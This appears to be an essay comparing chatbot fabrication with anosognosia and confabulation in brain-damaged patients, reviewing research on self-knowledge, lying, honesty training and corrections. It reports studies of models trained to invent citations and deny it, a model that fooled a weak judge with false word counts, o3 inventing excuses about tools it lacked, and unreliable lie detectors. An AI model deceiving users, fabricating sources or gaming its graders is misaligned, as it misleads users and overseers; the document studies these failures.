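Elaboration can happen without any of these failures. Ackil and Zaragoza's witnesses knew they were guessing when they first answered, and did so because the interviewer insisted. Their confusion about the source came later. A model whose training rewarded guesses over admissions of ignorance could likewise make up the number of violinists in the study, even if its context included a note that the study was a guess.

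## Anosognosia, self-knowledge and the question of lying

After a stroke paralyses the left side of the body, some patients are convinced that nothing is wrong with it. When a doctor asks such a patient to raise both arms, he raises the right one and insists that the left went up too. The neurologist Joseph Babinski named this condition anosognosia in 1914. The term means unawareness or denial of one's own deficit after brain damage or disease. Anosognosia suggests another reason why a chatbot might keep adding to its violin study, which is that the model may be unable to detect that it knows of no such study. But if it can detect this and answers anyway, its behaviour looks more like lying than anosognosia.

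### Paralysis, blindness and amnesia that patients do not notice

McGlynn and Schacter (1989), in *Unawareness of deficits in neuropsychological syndromes*, reviewed about a century of cases of such unawareness. One woman could describe her stroke, including her fall and her failure to get up, but said only that it was "as if I had been paralysed". A 76-year-old woman knew that her memory was poor and that her left arm was paralysed, yet denied that her left leg was. General confusion cannot easily explain such specific unawareness. *The neurological implications of metacognition* (2026) reports unawareness in 10–18% of patients whose stroke has recently weakened one side of the body.

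Patients who are blind but insist that they can see have Anton's syndrome. One was a 30-year-old soldier who had lost his sight to a bullet through the back of the head. He claimed to read the newspapers, and whenever doctors asked what was in them, he said the war, as always. If they asked him to read aloud, he said he had a headache, the room was too dark, or he needed good glasses. Under pressure he sometimes admitted quietly that his sight was poor, then went back to making excuses. His doctors noted no defect of memory or intellect. According to *Anton syndrome after subarachnoid hemorrhage and delayed cerebral ischemia*, most people blinded by damage to the brain's visual areas know that they are blind, so this damage alone does not produce the syndrome.

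Amnesic patients vary more in how aware they are of their memory loss. In a large study of Korsakoff's syndrome from the 1960s, none of the patients grasped the full extent of their loss, though some admitted to being bad at names or dates. The patient H.M., who became amnesic after surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes, knew that his memory had failed, as do most amnesic patients with intact frontal lobes. McGlynn and Schacter studied a man who, for about 18 months after a burst aneurysm, conceded only a slight memory problem and planned to return to his job as a manager. On questionnaires he greatly overrated his own memory but judged his wife's accurately, so he had not lost the ability to judge memory in general.

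McGlynn and Schacter use "anosognosia" only for patients who cannot become aware of a deficit. They distinguish it from motivated denial, in which a patient knows of the deficit at some level but will not face it, and from indifference, in which a patient knows but does not care. The term's use has since widened, and Pia, Amador and colleagues (2026), in *Anosognosia in neurological and psychiatric disorders*, apply it to impaired awareness of cognitive, behavioural and psychiatric symptoms as well as neurological ones.

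### Which comes first, unawareness or confabulation

Anosognosia and confabulation often occur together, but patients can have anosognosia without confabulating. Babinski's paralysed patients were unaware of their paralysis but did not confabulate, and many patients with Korsakoff's syndrome stop confabulating while remaining unaware of how bad their memory is. McGlynn and Schacter found no good evidence of patients who confabulate while fully aware of their deficit. They concluded that unawareness may be necessary for confabulation but is not sufficient for it.

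Their main evidence is that confabulation fades as awareness returns. One severely confabulating patient improved after an operation to drain fluid from his brain. He began taking longer to answer and correcting himself, as if he had started checking his answers. But a healing brain might recover both abilities together without either depending on the other. McGlynn and Schacter also complain that most of the older studies relied on a doctor's impression of what the patient knew.

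In *Anosognosia and Visuoverbal Confabulation*, Feinberg (1994) found signs of an influence in the other direction. His group tested nine patients with right-hemisphere strokes, left-sided weakness and impaired vision on the left. Only some of them denied the weakness. The researchers showed them objects on the left, either briefly or for longer, and recorded whether they named each object correctly, named it wrongly or admitted not seeing it. After brief showings, the patients who denied their weakness gave more wrong names than the others and less often admitted not seeing the object. Longer showings helped the other patients name more objects correctly, but those who denied their weakness still made more errors.

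The result is interesting because denial of a weak arm was associated with invented answers about something unrelated to the arm, vision. The two groups did not differ in the size or location of the damage, though nine patients are too few to rule out such differences. Feinberg's group concluded that confabulation is an important determinant of anosognosia. A patient who invents an object wherever sight fails never experiences a gap that might reveal the problem.

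A 1962 experiment, which McGlynn and Schacter describe, also suggests that confabulation contributes to anosognosia. Elizabeth Warrington showed figures to 20 patients who were blind in half of their visual field, placing each figure so that half of it fell in the blind part. All 11 patients who were unaware of their blindness reported seeing whole figures, and none of the nine aware patients did. *Anosognosia, completion and confabulation*, a later review, proposes the same contribution.

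The two directions are compatible, since unawareness could allow a patient to confabulate and the confabulation could then hide the evidence that would have made the patient aware. Something similar might happen in a chat. Before the follow-up questions, the violin study has no sample size, authors or journal, which is a reason to doubt it. Each elaboration fills one of these gaps, so by the fourth turn the study looks well documented.

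### Hirstein's six conditions

The philosopher William Hirstein makes failed self-knowledge part of what confabulation is. Hirstein, in his 2009 *Introduction* to a collection of essays on the subject, holds that a person confabulates a claim if and only if the person

1. makes the claim,
2. believes it,
3. has it on poor grounds,
4. does not know that the grounds are poor,
5. should know that they are poor, and
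6. is confident of it.

He explains these conditions with a theory of two failures. First, damage to memory or perception produces a poorly grounded thought. Then the brain's executive processes, which check and correct such thoughts, fail to reject it. A patient with only the first kind of damage would notice the problem and say so, as H.M. did. The fifth condition is that a properly working brain would have caught the error.

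A confabulation can be true under this definition. If a patient names the wrong day of the week four times and then happens to name the right one, Hirstein would still call the fifth answer a confabulation. For the same reason, a model's lucky guess at a birthday counts as a fabrication.

The main objection is that Hirstein's definition is too broad. Many researchers restrict "confabulation" to its original meaning, false reports of memories, but his definition also covers patients who deny their paralysis or blindness, or who take their relatives for impostors. If these conditions have different causes, a shared name will encourage people to apply findings about one to another. Hirstein replies that they all involve damage to both a source of knowledge and a checking process, but the evidence for this is incomplete. McGlynn and Schacter mention four amnesic patients who were unaware of their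 memory loss although scans showed no frontal damage, the kind that should disable the checking process. The patients' behaviour did suggest frontal problems, so these cases challenge the theory but don't refute it.

The chatbot with the violin study clearly meets the first and third conditions, since it makes a claim and has no grounds for it. Its prose sounds confident, but that is not the same as the certainty Hirstein describes in patients. It is disputed whether the chatbot believes the claim and whether it registers the lack of grounds. The fifth condition is also doubtful, because it presupposes a check that should have worked. Hirstein quotes a looser definition from Max Coltheart and Martha Turner, "providing an answer to an unanswerable question". This fits the chatbot's answer about the sample size, but it would also fit the witnesses who knowingly guessed because an interviewer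 insisted.

### The argument that models are anosognosic

Put as an argument, the comparison has three premises:

- The model has a deficit, such as having no knowledge of any 2014 study of violinists.
- Nothing in the model registers this deficit.
- A speaker can report only a deficit that it registers.

It follows that the model cannot report the deficit and will answer as though it had none.

The deficit in anosognosia is the loss of an ability, which the patient does not recognise. Not knowing Adam Kalai's birthday is ordinary ignorance, not a deficit of this kind. The closest match among models is o3, which claimed to have used a laptop that did not exist. Transluce's researchers suggested that o3 was acting as though it still had the code tools from its training. If so, it resembles a patient who says he has raised his paralysed arm, because both report an action that they could once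 have performed. A model that invents a sample size has lost no comparable ability.

The deficit could instead be the tendency to fabricate. Chatbots will readily agree that they sometimes make things up, yet give no warning when they fabricate a detail such as the sixty-four violinists. McGlynn and Schacter describe a similar split in aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Many aphasic patients know they have a language disorder but have difficulty detecting their errors as they speak. This failure is narrower than anosognosia and matches most chatbots more closely.

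Researchers can examine a model's internal activity to test the claim that nothing in it registers its ignorance. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku by tracing how patterns of internal activity, which they call features, influence one another and the answer. One group of features, active by default, leads the model to say that it cannot answer. A familiar name activates other features that suppress this group. The model therefore answered "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer about the made-up Michael Batkin. When the researchers artificially activated the features for known answers, the model said that Batkin played chess.

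So at least one model had an internal signal for missing knowledge, and the signal affected its answers. But the signal mostly tracked whether a name was familiar, which is different from whether the model had learned the fact in question. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Apparently, his name was familiar enough to suppress the model's default refusal even though the model had not learned which papers he wrote. This would help explain why models in HalluHard gave false answers more often about obscure real items than about invented ones.

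The finding comes from a few examples in a small and now old model, and the researchers say that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also did not test names that the model itself had introduced, so it is unclear what happens after the first fabrication. Once the context contains several sentences about Lindqvist and Marsh, the names might become familiar enough to weaken the refusal, or the model might still treat them as unknown.

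### Models that cannot report their own precision

Developers often quantize a model, which means storing its parameters with fewer binary digits (bits) so that it needs less memory. This can make the model slightly or severely worse. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata, October 2026) applies the clinical term to language models and tests whether they can tell that this has happened to them. Izawa and colleagues reduced the parameters of four open models, each with between 8 and 32 billion parameters, from 16 bits to 8 or 4. They then asked each version, in 240 different forms, whether it had an anomaly, whether it was quantized and how many bits it used.

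The 8-bit models answered much as the 16-bit ones did. Some 4-bit models changed their answers, but not in a consistent direction, and the researchers attribute the changes to general damage rather than awareness. Showing a model a sample of its own writing first made no consistent difference, which is unsurprising because the writing contained few signs of the model's precision. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to sort texts by the precision of the model that wrote them. It got just under 40% right, compared with 33% for guessing among three options.

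However, a probe of the models' internal activity as they processed a prompt could identify the precision almost perfectly after the first quantized layer. Izawa and colleagues conclude that the models carry a fingerprint of their condition but cannot read it. They then trained a small set of added parameters, shared by the 16-, 8- and 4-bit versions, to answer the question about bits. Accuracy reached 100%, but it collapsed when they used a different quantization method, or even a different setting of the same method, and the 8-bit models then answered "16-bit". The models had learned to label particular fingerprints but had no general ability to notice reduced precision.

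The word "fingerprint" may suggest more than the experiment found. The probe learned from all three versions, so it could pick up how they differ. A 4-bit model has no other version's activity to compare with its own, so it may not be able to detect a difference that is obvious to the researchers. Izawa and colleagues seem to recognise this, since they suggest having a model memorise what its activity looks like at full precision.

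They also note limits to the clinical analogy. Brain damage disables monitoring that patients used to have, while models probably never developed it. Reduced precision concerns how a model runs and has little to do with whether it encountered a study in training. The general lesson for elaboration is that information can be present in a model's internal activity without affecting the model's statements about itself. A model's failure to report something is therefore not good evidence that the information was absent from that activity.

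### Unregistered, unused and concealed

Neurologists faced a similar problem in explaining anosognosia. In 1965 Norman Geschwind proposed that damage to the right hemisphere cuts the brain's speech areas off from information about the paralysed limb, so the patient talks without that information. McGlynn and Schacter objected that such a patient should still be able to show awareness without words, for example by pointing to the paralysed arm, and should accept the truth when told. Patients typically do neither. McGlynn and Schacter's own model has a separate system for conscious awareness, which damage can disconnect from memory, perception or language individually. *Toward a Cognitive Neuropsychology of Awareness* (Schacter, 1990) discusses anosognosia alongside implicit knowledge, which affects what people do even though they have little awareness of it.

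One of their cases comes closer to a model's situation than the paralysed patients do. After a left-hemisphere stroke, a man spoke meaningless jargon that he considered very good English. He could recognise the fault only when the words seemed to be someone else's. He was satisfied with a recording of his own speech, but when researchers played him the same words in another person's voice, he called them incomprehensible and bad English. He also rejected his own writing once somebody had copied it out in a different hand.

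Something comparable happens in models that developers have trained to avoid certain subjects. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, asked two Chinese Qwen3 models 90 questions about topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models often gave false answers, but they evidently had the correct information, because they sometimes answered correctly. In ten attempts per question, the smaller model revealed 26% of the relevant facts. After training that encouraged honesty, it revealed 73%. That training covered unrelated subjects, so it could not have taught the model the missing facts.

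The researchers then had the models judge their own false answers. Like the man with the jargon, the models did better when the words did not seem to be their own. When the researchers presented an answer as another model's work, the models judged it nearly as well as an uncensored model did. They did worse when asked directly whether their last reply had contained inaccuracies. The larger model reported more errors that it had not made, and the smaller one reported errors more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

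The resemblance is limited because Casademunt's models knew the facts and could check the answer against them, while the chatbot with the violin study has no true sample size to check against. An accurate verdict on an answer also does not show why the model gave that answer. The model might have concealed what it knew, or it might have produced the approved sentence automatically because training had strengthened that response.

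In patients, too, the same words can come from different states of mind. *Studying lack of awareness of cognitive decline in neurodegenerative diseases* describes two people with mild cognitive impairment who both said that their memory was normal for their age. A doctor could not have told them apart from those first answers alone. One later admitted that she had known about her difficulties but had been too anxious to acknowledge them. The other kept to his account and showed no anxiety.

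| State of the speaker | Example in patients | Nearest example in models |
|---|---|---|
| No signal of the problem | Warrington's patients who saw whole figures | Claude 3.5 Haiku asked about Karpathy's papers, if familiarity had switched off its only warning |
| A signal or ability that does not reach the answer | The man who rejected his own jargon only in another voice | Qwen3 models that judged their false answers well when told that another model wrote them |
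| Concealment | The woman too anxious to admit her memory problems | A model trained to invent citations and deny it |

For their lie-detection study *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 versions of Qwen models to have a hidden behaviour. One kind fabricated academic citations when users asked about AI safety. It referred explicitly to the fabrication in its written reasoning but denied it in its visible answer. An invented reference can therefore be about as clear a case of deliberate deception as is possible in a model, although here the researchers designed the deception.

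Cooney and colleagues define lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false, though in everyday use the word also implies an intention to deceive. They require the model to hold the contrary belief in the same context in which it makes the statement, whereas some earlier researchers counted a model as lying if it held that belief in any context. The snowballed hallucinations that GPT-4 rejected in a fresh session would all be lies under the looser rule, but under the stricter rule they count as lies only if there is evidence that GPT-4 recognised them as false while writing them.

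Outsiders cannot yet reliably establish whether a model is lying. Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors and scored them by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies and the share of honest answers classified correctly. Guessing scores 0.5. Three of the detectors used the model's internal activity or its word probabilities. They typically scored between 0.81 and 0.85 when a prompt had told the model to lie, but only between 0.50 and 0.65 on models trained to lie. The fourth, a judge that read the model's reasoning, scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs. The researchers also surveyed seven families of models that other groups had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. A model that learns to call the sky green may sincerely believe it, or may have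 acquired what Cooney and colleagues call a conditioned reflex.

### What a model believes when it plays a part

Researchers can use role-play to study this gap between saying and believing, because they know which of the character's statements are false. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play 15 characters from the past, ten of them historical figures such as Darwin. They then examined false statements that the character would have accepted, such as the claim that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether.

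To measure belief, they trained a probe on 800 true and 800 false statements and set its scale so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. They also tested behaviour. They put a false claim into the model's reply, responded with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and noted whether the model defended it. In another test they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The character came from a prompt, from examples in the context, from training on in-character answers, or from a more thorough method named Open Character Training. For comparison they included emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were as follows:

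| Training | Shift of false claims towards "true" | Defended under challenge | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The misaligned model's shift of 0.28 was measured on a different kind of falsehood, statements that deny or endorse historical atrocities. Prompts, examples and training on in-character answers changed what the model said but hardly changed how it represented the truth. When challenged, the model trained on in-character answers often withdrew false statements that its character would have accepted, while still speaking as Darwin or another character. It was not just giving way to any challenge, since it defended 65% of the true statements that its character would have accepted. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that such a model is playing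 a role, whereas deeper forms of training begin to change what a model treats as true.

This is good evidence that a model can assert something fluently and confidently while its representation of the facts barely changes, but it is weaker evidence about lying. The probe read each statement from the user's side of the conversation, so it did not measure what the model represented while making the claim. The researchers concede that the probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is. Role-play also differs from lying, because an actor who says that light travels through the aether deceives nobody if the audience knows it is watching a play. The user who asks about violinists is not aware of any such performance.

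The method also depends on the model contradicting facts it has learned, as when Llama, playing Darwin, denies modern physics. A model has learned no facts about a study it invented, so a middling score for "sixty-four violinists took part" would not show whether the model disbelieved the number, was unsure of it or had no view.

### "Honest lying"

Moscovitch called confabulation "honest lying", and the phrase is an appealing description of what models do. A chatbot that invents a sample size usually gains nothing that anyone has identified, and its training rewarded guesses whether or not there was a user to mislead. GPT-4 showed no sign of planning to deceive when it justified a wrong answer with a false factorisation. If familiarity with a topic suppresses the only warning the model has, its fabrication may be as innocent as a patient's confabulation.

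Hirstein objects that the phrase "honest lying" is too broad even for patients, since honest mistakes, jokes and stories are also false claims made without intent to deceive. The word "honest" is a further problem for models because it implies that the speaker believes the claim, and Sturgeon's experiment shows that a confident assertion reveals little about belief. "Lying" is also a problem, because it implies that the model believes the claim is false.

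The probability of a word measures how likely the text is to continue with it, which is not the same as a degree of belief. A true sentence can have a low probability simply because there are many other ways to phrase it. One could argue that a model that considers a hundred sample sizes equally plausible and picks sixty-four should regard that number as 99% likely to be wrong, but this treats the probability of a word as a degree of belief.

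If the answer contains a lie, it is more likely to be in what the answer implies. Someone who says that sixty-four violinists took part implies that he knows about the study, and a model that fabricates does not. Whether it misrepresents itself knowingly depends on whether it registers its ignorance at that moment, and the evidence on that is mixed. Claude 3.5 Haiku registered its ignorance of an unknown name and acted on it. Izawa and colleagues cite research in which models estimated fairly accurately what they knew, and other research in which they showed no more access to their own states than an outsider could infer. The term "honest lying" is therefore too generous when a model registers its ignorance and too harsh when it does not, and the text of a single answer will rarely show which is the case.

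Whether a false statement counts as a lie can depend on when in the conversation it is made. When o3 first gave its prime number, it may not have detected a problem. By the time it claimed to have miscopied the number, the user had shown that the number was not prime, and the conversation contained no trace of any program. HW also made up further explanations after agreeing that his story was strange, but brain damage had impaired his ability to check them. No equivalent impairment is known to have prevented o3 from checking, so its excuse is harder to call honest than its original answer.

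## What correction works in patients and in models

If models and patients make things up for similar reasons, similar corrections should help both. But a shared remedy would be weak evidence of similar causes, since aspirin eases headaches with quite different causes. A correction that works in one and fails in the other would be more informative.

### A treatment for confabulation

A clinical trial at a hospital in Granada, Spain, tested such a correction. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* describes its 20 patients, most of whom had had a stroke or head injury. All had confabulated for at least three months without improving, and they acted on their false memories, for instance by trying to leave for work.

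Ten patients had nine treatment sessions over three weeks, while the other ten waited. In each session, the patient studied 12 items, such as pictures, news reports or photographs from their own life, and recalled them immediately and again after ten minutes. The patient also had to say whether they had seen, heard or imagined each item, and who had presented it. The therapist then went through every error, showed the original item again, and advised the patient that not answering was better than guessing.

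The researchers measured the effect in separate sessions without feedback, using different material:

| Average score | Treated, before | Treated, after | Waiting, before | Waiting, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulations | 30.0 | 8.1 | 29.9 | 35.5 |
| Correct answers | 22.0 | 42.6 | 20.9 | 22.0 |
| No answer | 26.3 | 22.3 | 29.5 | 19.2 |
| Errors about the source | 25.1 | 12.2 | 25.7 | 30.2 |

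Five of the waiting patients later had the treatment, and their average fell to 11.0 confabulations. After treatment, only one of the ten patients in the first treated group still acted on false memories, while everyone in the waiting group still did after three weeks.

The treated patients gave almost twice as many correct answers as before and left about as many questions unanswered, so they did not improve by answering fewer questions. By contrast, the safeguard that Kalai's group tested on models reduced GPT-5's wrong answers but also removed some right ones.

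The treatment did not significantly improve patients' results on ordinary tests of learning and recall, so it had not repaired their memories. The researchers argue that three weeks is too short to restore an ability destroyed by the injury, and that the patients could still check their memories but were not doing so. This resembles Tsui's finding that models overlook errors they are able to correct. But the treatment combined practice in paying attention, questions about sources, feedback and advice against guessing, so the trial could not show which of these mattered.

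The trial also had weaknesses. The researchers did not assign patients at random, the therapist knew who was in which group, and the patients waiting for treatment received no comparable attention. The tests resembled the treatment, although confabulations also fell in Dalla Barba's interview, from an average of 17.4 to 7.4 across all 15 treated patients. The researchers excluded people with a history of alcohol abuse, so the results may not apply to most patients with Korsakoff's syndrome.

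The waiting group's decline is the closest clinical evidence of escalation. The researchers suggest that letting patients confabulate leads them to confabulate more. But the second test reused the material from the first, which may have given patients more old memories to mix up with new ones.

### Why clinicians need evidence from outside

A coherent account is poor evidence that a patient's memory is right. HW's story about adopting his children was false, even though it made his account more coherent. Clinicians therefore compare what a patient says with records or with what relatives know. In the Granada trial, relatives supplied the photographs and biographical details in advance. The researchers left imagined items out of the sessions on personal memories because they would have been hard to compare with reality.

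Families often argue with confabulating patients, but they seldom have conclusive evidence, and the patient can usually explain away what they do have. The researchers think that such occasional confrontation can even increase confabulation. The therapist, by contrast, could correct every error and show the proof immediately.

Asking the chatbot who wrote the violin study and which journal published it only tests whether its answers are coherent. Searching a library catalogue would check them against an outside source, as asking relatives does for a patient's account. Even after such a check, a correction usually lasts only as long as it stays in the model's context, whereas the patients still did better in tests held after their treatment had ended.

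### Asking again in a fresh session

A user who cannot check a catalogue might ask the chatbot "Are you sure?" The model then has both its fabricated reply and the user's doubt in its context. The reply makes it more likely to repeat the claim, while the doubt makes it more likely to retract it, and the user cannot tell how much of the answer comes from what the model learned in training.

Checking the claim in a fresh session removes both influences. The user first turns the claim into a neutral question, such as "What studies have tested whether naps help violinists?", because asking about "the study by Lindqvist and Marsh" would reintroduce the fabrication. The user then asks the question in several new conversations, with any stored notes about the user switched off, and compares the answers with the original claim. If the study never reappears, the model probably made it up, but even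 if it does reappear, the user still has to look for a record of it.

The hypothetical figures below show why repetition within one conversation is very weak evidence. Suppose the model is equally likely to have learned the sample size of sixty-four from a real source or to have invented it. The user asks for the sample size again, and the model repeats the number.

| Where the user asks again | Chance of repeating a learned number | Chance of repeating an invented number | Chance that a repeated number was learned |
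|---|---|---|---|
| Same conversation | 99% | 95% | 51% |
| Fresh session | 90% | 2% | 98% |

If the model repeats a number in the same conversation, the chance that it learned the number (last column) rises only from 50% to 51%, because the model can read its first answer. Repetition in a fresh session is stronger evidence, because an invented number is unlikely to come up twice by accident. Even a number the model learned may be false, because training text can be wrong.

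### Measuring how much the answers vary

Farquhar and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a measurement called semantic entropy. Their method asks a model the same question ten times and groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, a simple version of the measure is

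H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy H is 0 bits. If six give one answer, three give another and one gives a third, H is about 1.3 bits, and if all ten differ in meaning, it is about 3.3 bits. A high value means the model may be guessing, which fits the researchers' definition of confabulation as arbitrary error.

Llama 2, for example, gave a different function for the protein STARD10 each time it was asked, but consistently named Portugal as the home of fado music. The method can also group answers wrongly. It raised a false alarm when some answers dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998, because it treated them as different answers.

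Semantic entropy scored 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Variation in the exact wording scored 0.69. The models tested are now old, but the method does not depend on a particular model.

The researchers also adapted the method to biographies written by GPT-4. They split each biography into separate claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and collected three new answers to every question. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. A user could check a chatbot's description of the violin study the same way, provided the new answers came from sessions that didn't include the original description.

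Checking whether repeated answers agree cannot detect an error that a model makes every time. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to 100 trivia questions with three further attempts at each. One model repeated its wrong answer in all three attempts for four of its nine errors, and another did so for two of eight. Confidence ratings requested along with the answers predicted correctness better, scoring 0.96 and 0.94 for the two models, against 0.77 and 0.79 for agreement. These scores are imprecise because the models made so few errors. The ratings were much less informative about claims in biographies, which are closer to the details a user asks for in a follow-up question.

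Variation between sessions is also evidence about why the model elaborates. If the model gives a different number of violinists in every fresh session, it is guessing anyway, and the conversation only determines which guess it keeps.

### Rewarding a model for admitting mistakes

Developers have also tried training models to report their own failures. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which the model answers the user and then, in response to a separate instruction, writes a report on that answer. The report lists what the answer should have done, whether it did so, and anything the model was unsure about. During training, one reward scores the answer and another scores only the honesty of the report, so the model is not penalized for admitting a fault.

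OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, including cheating and hallucination. On average, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those in which it behaved well. If it misbehaved in a fifth of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those. The average also combines several kinds of misbehaviour, so it does not show how often the model admits to inventing facts.

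In one task, OpenAI trained a model to write sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words, and deliberately used a weak judge that was bad at counting. The model learned to fool the judge by putting "(12)" and "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, but its confession acknowledged that the counts were wrong. The same judge scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate during training, and the model eventually admitted nearly all of its failures. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that a judge can easily verify an admission once the model has pointed out the fault.

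An admission about the violin study would be harder to verify, because the judge would have to establish that no such study exists. The model must also recognise its mistake before it can admit it. OpenAI reports that almost all the missed confessions occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise it had made a mistake. A model that mistakes its guess for knowledge could therefore confess honestly and still leave the guess out.

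When a confession reveals a fabrication, it is evidence that the model could detect the problem, and it suggests that the reward for a good-looking answer had discouraged the model from admitting it. But the model might have noticed the problem only while writing the confession. Barak and colleagues point out that a confessing model can draw on the internal activity behind its first answer, including reasoning it never wrote down. They have not yet tested whether this access makes the model more accurate about its own answers than about another model's.

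Results from a different training method suggest that recognising one's own errors is the harder part. In *off policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, Chaurasia, Tan and Li trained versions of GPT-4.1 on conversations in which the assistant gives an answer, sometimes a wrong one, and then says truthfully whether it was wrong. Some versions learned from GPT-4.1's own mistakes, others from wrong answers it never gave. Both kinds later rejected 89% of wrong answers that GPT-4.1 would not have given. But when the wrong answers were ones GPT-4.1 did tend to give, the versions trained on its own mistakes rejected only 47%, and the others only 27%.

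Training models on wrong answers they hadn't produced themselves made them more willing to reveal hidden goals, but also less accurate. On questions the original model could answer, they were wrong 48% of the time, compared with 11% for models trained on their own mistakes. Chaurasia and colleagues think this happened because the training conversations taught the models to give wrong answers as well as to admit them. OpenAI's method avoids this problem by continuing to reward good answers separately.

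Even without extra training, GPT-4.1 readily admitted to wrong answers that the researchers had put into its replies. It no longer did so reliably when a prompt told it to defend its answer.

Models can also confess to things they have not done. When Cooney and colleagues questioned Llama 3.3 70B about hidden behaviours that nobody had trained into it, it confessed to inventing citations in 8 of 40 answers. Two Qwen models each did so once. Some of these confessions may have been partly true, since ordinary models do invent citations, but a confession still needs checking against a record.

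### Training a model to answer as if starting afresh

The model's answer in a fresh session can itself serve as a training target. Chen and colleagues developed this method to overcome contextual inertia, a model's tendency to stick to its earlier reasoning. They collected conversations in which a model did worse than when it received all the user's information in one message. They then used reinforcement learning to improve the final reply, with the reward

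reward = correctness + α × anchor

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a small weight. The anchor measures how probable the reply would be if the original model were given all the user's information in one message, without its own earlier replies. It is the geometric mean of the reply's token probabilities, so a reply isn't penalized for being long. A reply that makes sense only as a continuation of an earlier mistake should get a low anchor score.

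The table shows the share of mathematics problems that four small models solved when the user gave the information over several turns:

| Model | Before training | Rewarded for correctness only | With the anchor as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47% | 61% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 49% | 64% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64% | 80% | 86% |
| Qwen3 4B | 77% | 84% | 90% |

Rewarding correctness produced most of the improvement in three of the four models, and the anchor added 4 to 8 points. Training with the anchor alone worked about as well as the full method. After training, the models' final replies still resembled their previous replies when the conversation had been going well, but resembled them less when it had gone wrong. The models also improved at programming, although the training used only mathematics.

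Training can therefore weaken the influence of earlier replies without changing the model's architecture, which is further evidence against Borrill's claim that the architecture makes these errors unavoidable. The method would probably help with fabrications only if the model behaves better in a fresh session. If it responds in a fresh session that it has no sample size, it would learn to do the same after fabricating the study, but a model that guesses in both situations would learn to keep guessing.

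### Deleting or correcting the record

Deleting the bad reply and trying again is a simpler remedy, but it can make a model repeat its mistakes more often. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested this with a very small model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, acting as an office assistant in 24 simulated tasks. When the failed steps stayed in the context, 31% of the model's failed actions exactly repeated an earlier failure. When the software deleted those steps, 80% did.

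The software always picked the most probable token, so restoring the context that had led to the error reproduced it. Some randomness would have given the model a chance to do something else. In six small models, however, keeping a failed command and its error message in the record also made a repeat more likely, raising its average probability from 6% to 54% among four possible actions. Most of the increase came from the command being in the text, regardless of the reported result. Replacing the command with a short description of the failure reduced exact repeats in the office tasks from 31% to 16%, but the model did not complete more tasks.

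Deleting the fabricated reply about the violin study would remove the pressure to stay consistent with it, but not whatever caused the model to fabricate in the first place. If the user asked the original question again, the model could produce the same study or invent another. Asking again differs from a neutral check in a fresh session because the user wants a new answer and may accept whatever the model produces.

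Two studies from November 2026 examined larger models. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested whether models stopped and told the user when a tool failed for a reason they could not fix. Llama 3.3 70B did so 95% of the time when it received the original error. When the software deleted the failed step and added a note about it to the user's earlier message, the rate dropped to 2%, even though the note included an instruction to stop. When the software kept the failed step and put the same note in a new user message, the rate rose to 100%. Across all the models, deleting the failed step did little harm as long as the note came in a new message, so the note's position seems to have mattered a great deal.

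In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over a planning task from agents that had already saved a wrong value. The new agents got 66% of the next values right if a note identified the error and gave the correct value, compared with 51% after an uninformative note. When the researchers rewrote the history as though the earlier agent had saved the correct value, the share they got right fell from 50% to 44%, because the wrong value was still in the plan. Similarly, deleting *Varghese* from the chat with ChatGPT would have left it in the lawyers' court filing.

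The treatment in Granada also kept each error visible beside the correct item. This suggests that evidence about a particular error can help both patients and models, but it does not show that their errors share a cause, since an accurate correction would help almost anyone who had made a mistake. A follow-up by Pakhomov and colleagues found no clear benefit from a note that pointed out the error without giving the correct value. An invented study has no correct value, so anyone correcting it would have to state that the study does not exist.

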